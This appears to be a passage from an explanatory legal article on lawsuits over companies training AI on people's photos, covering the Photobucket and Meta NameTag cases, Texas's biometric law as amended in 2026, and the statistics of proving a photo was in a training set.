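The photo storage site Photobucket holds billions of pictures, many uploaded years before companies wanted them for AI. A suit filed in Colorado in December 2024 alleges that Photobucket used more than 13 billion photos to train AI systems without users' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Sued for Training AI With Photos Without Consent* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Loevy & Loevy's *MySpace-Era Website Photobucket Sued for Selling User’s Biometric Data* that the company emailed users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts, and that either way users could not see their photos until they accepted terms that let the company license them. Photobucket allegedly treated anyone who ignored the emails for 45 days as having agreed.

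In March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer let most of the claims against Photobucket survive. He held that keeping an account isn't "continued use" that binds someone to new terms, according to the law firm Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*. This is the closest an American court has come in these cases to requiring fresh consent, but it was an early ruling about contracts and did not decide whether Photobucket broke the law. The judge also sent one plaintiff to private arbitration because the terms she originally accepted included a warning that the company could impose new ones. He paused everyone else's claims until the arbitration ends, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026).

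The plaintiffs also proposed a class of non-users who appear in other people's photos. These people accepted no terms, so Photobucket can't argue that they agreed to arbitration or consented by staying silent. But the ruling on continued use doesn't help them, because it protects people who have a contract with the company. They would have to rely mainly on the biometric laws and show that somebody measured their faces. The complaint names no buyers, according to Courthouse News, but the plaintiffs cite emails that told one of them his photos "may have already been sold" for AI training.

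### The 2026 suit over Meta's models

On September 4, 2026, a father and son from Illinois and a father and daughter from California filed a proposed class action against Meta in federal court in Illinois. They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, a face recognition system for its smart glasses. They also allege that Meta trained its image generators Emu and Muse Image on the photos, and that this training created and stored biometric information about the people in them. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), add that Meta's models can extract such information from pictures that users submit with a request. The complaint covers images of users and non-users, according to the identity verification company Sumsub (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

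Meta called the suit "without merit" and said it had been open about how it uses people's information to improve its AI, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta also said it had not released NameTag to consumers or decided what to do with it, according to InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026).

The claim about NameTag fits the Illinois law better than the claim about the image generators. A system that recognizes people has to compute face templates, and *Wired* reported that NameTag's code would compare faces seen through the glasses with templates on the wearer's phone. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Meta used uploaded photos to build NameTag. An image generator has to learn what faces look like but doesn't need to compute a template for each person, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that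 training it involved scanning face geometry. Their claims under California's laws on privacy and the commercial use of a person's likeness don't depend on such a scan.

The proposed national class covers people in the United States whose images were on Facebook or Instagram, or in requests to Meta's AI models, at any time since September 4, 2021. Unlike the Apple classes, it doesn't require members to have uploaded anything. The caterer would qualify if a guest had posted the party photo.

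In November Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs can't show that their specific photos were used, and that a financial services subsidiary exempts it from BIPA, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. BIPA exempts financial institutions and their affiliates that are subject to a federal law on financial privacy. A broad reading would let any technology company with a payments business ignore the Illinois law, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. But the Ninth Circuit noted in *Zellmer* that Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the result is harsh, so the exemption argument could succeed.

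In the separate suit over Meta's smart glasses, the claims made on behalf of bystanders also cover the use of recordings to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

### Texas's rule for photos that someone else posted

Texas has addressed bystanders more directly than Illinois. Its law requires a company to inform a person and get consent before capturing a record of their face geometry for a commercial purpose. Since January 1, 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, as amended by House Bill 149, has also specified that a photo's presence online does not by itself count as notice or consent, unless the person in the photo made it public. If the guest posts the party photo, a company can't treat that as consent from Anna or the caterer. The guest may have less protection than Anna, because the clause doesn't rule out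 treating a photo the guest posted of herself as consent.

The same bill exempted most AI training. The law no longer applies to biometric identifiers that a company processes or stores while developing or offering an AI system, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual.

| What a company does with the public party photo | What Texas law requires |
|---|---|
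| Trains an image generator or a general assistant | Nothing, even if the company records face geometry along the way |
| Computes templates for a product that identifies people | Notice to each person and their consent, which the guest's post doesn't supply |
| Collects templates for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose that isn't exempt | Secure storage, limits on disclosure, and deletion, with penalties for violations |

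The clause on later use in the table's last row applies the rules on possessing and destroying templates but doesn't explicitly apply the rule on consent. A company could therefore argue that it never needs consent from people whose templates it first collected for training.

If NameTag worked as the plaintiffs describe, it would fall outside the exemption, while Emu and Muse Image would probably fall inside it. This distinction makes sense if the main danger to the caterer is that strangers could identify her, but it doesn't help her if she objects to the training itself.

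Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, so neither Anna nor the caterer can sue under it. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over biometric data.

### Proving that a photo was in a training set

If the judge accepts Meta's argument about specific photos, few bystanders could sue over training, because the best evidence is in the company's own records. The FTC could describe when Everalbum built each dataset and how it chose the faces because the agency can demand documents while it investigates. A private plaintiff usually gets such documents only after a judge lets the case go forward, and the *Samsung* plaintiffs never got that far.

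Public datasets are easier to check than those behind commercial models, which companies rarely publish. In 2021 a website called Exposing.AI let people search several face datasets, including MegaFace and Diversity in Faces, for Flickr photos by entering the uploader's username or the photo's address. The guest could look up photos she had uploaded, but the caterer would have had to know who had photographed her.

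Someone could also test the model. If it reproduces the party photo almost exactly, that is strong evidence, but models do this for very few photos. A more sensitive method is to check whether the model handles the photo better than similar photos that it has never seen. Suppose a company trained on 100 out of 1,000 photos, and a test correctly flags 5 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 5 photos that the company used and 9 that it didn't, so the chance that a flagged photo was in the training set is only

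5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36 percent.

American civil courts normally require a plaintiff to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and this alone wouldn't do that. She would also need a copy of the photo and detailed access to the model, which companies seldom give outsiders.

The caterer might do better by arguing from how many photos the company used. Suppose it admits to training on one in ten public photos, chosen at random, and she appears in seven. The chance that it used at least one of them is

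1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52 percent,

and with 30 photos it rises to about 96 percent. She wouldn't know which photo it was, but a law that protects her face has little reason to require that. A judge might still want evidence about her in particular, and she would need to know how many public photos show her.

The company could settle the question by searching its dataset for the caterer's face. She could sign a consent form for herself, but under the Illinois law the company would also have to ask everyone else in the dataset.
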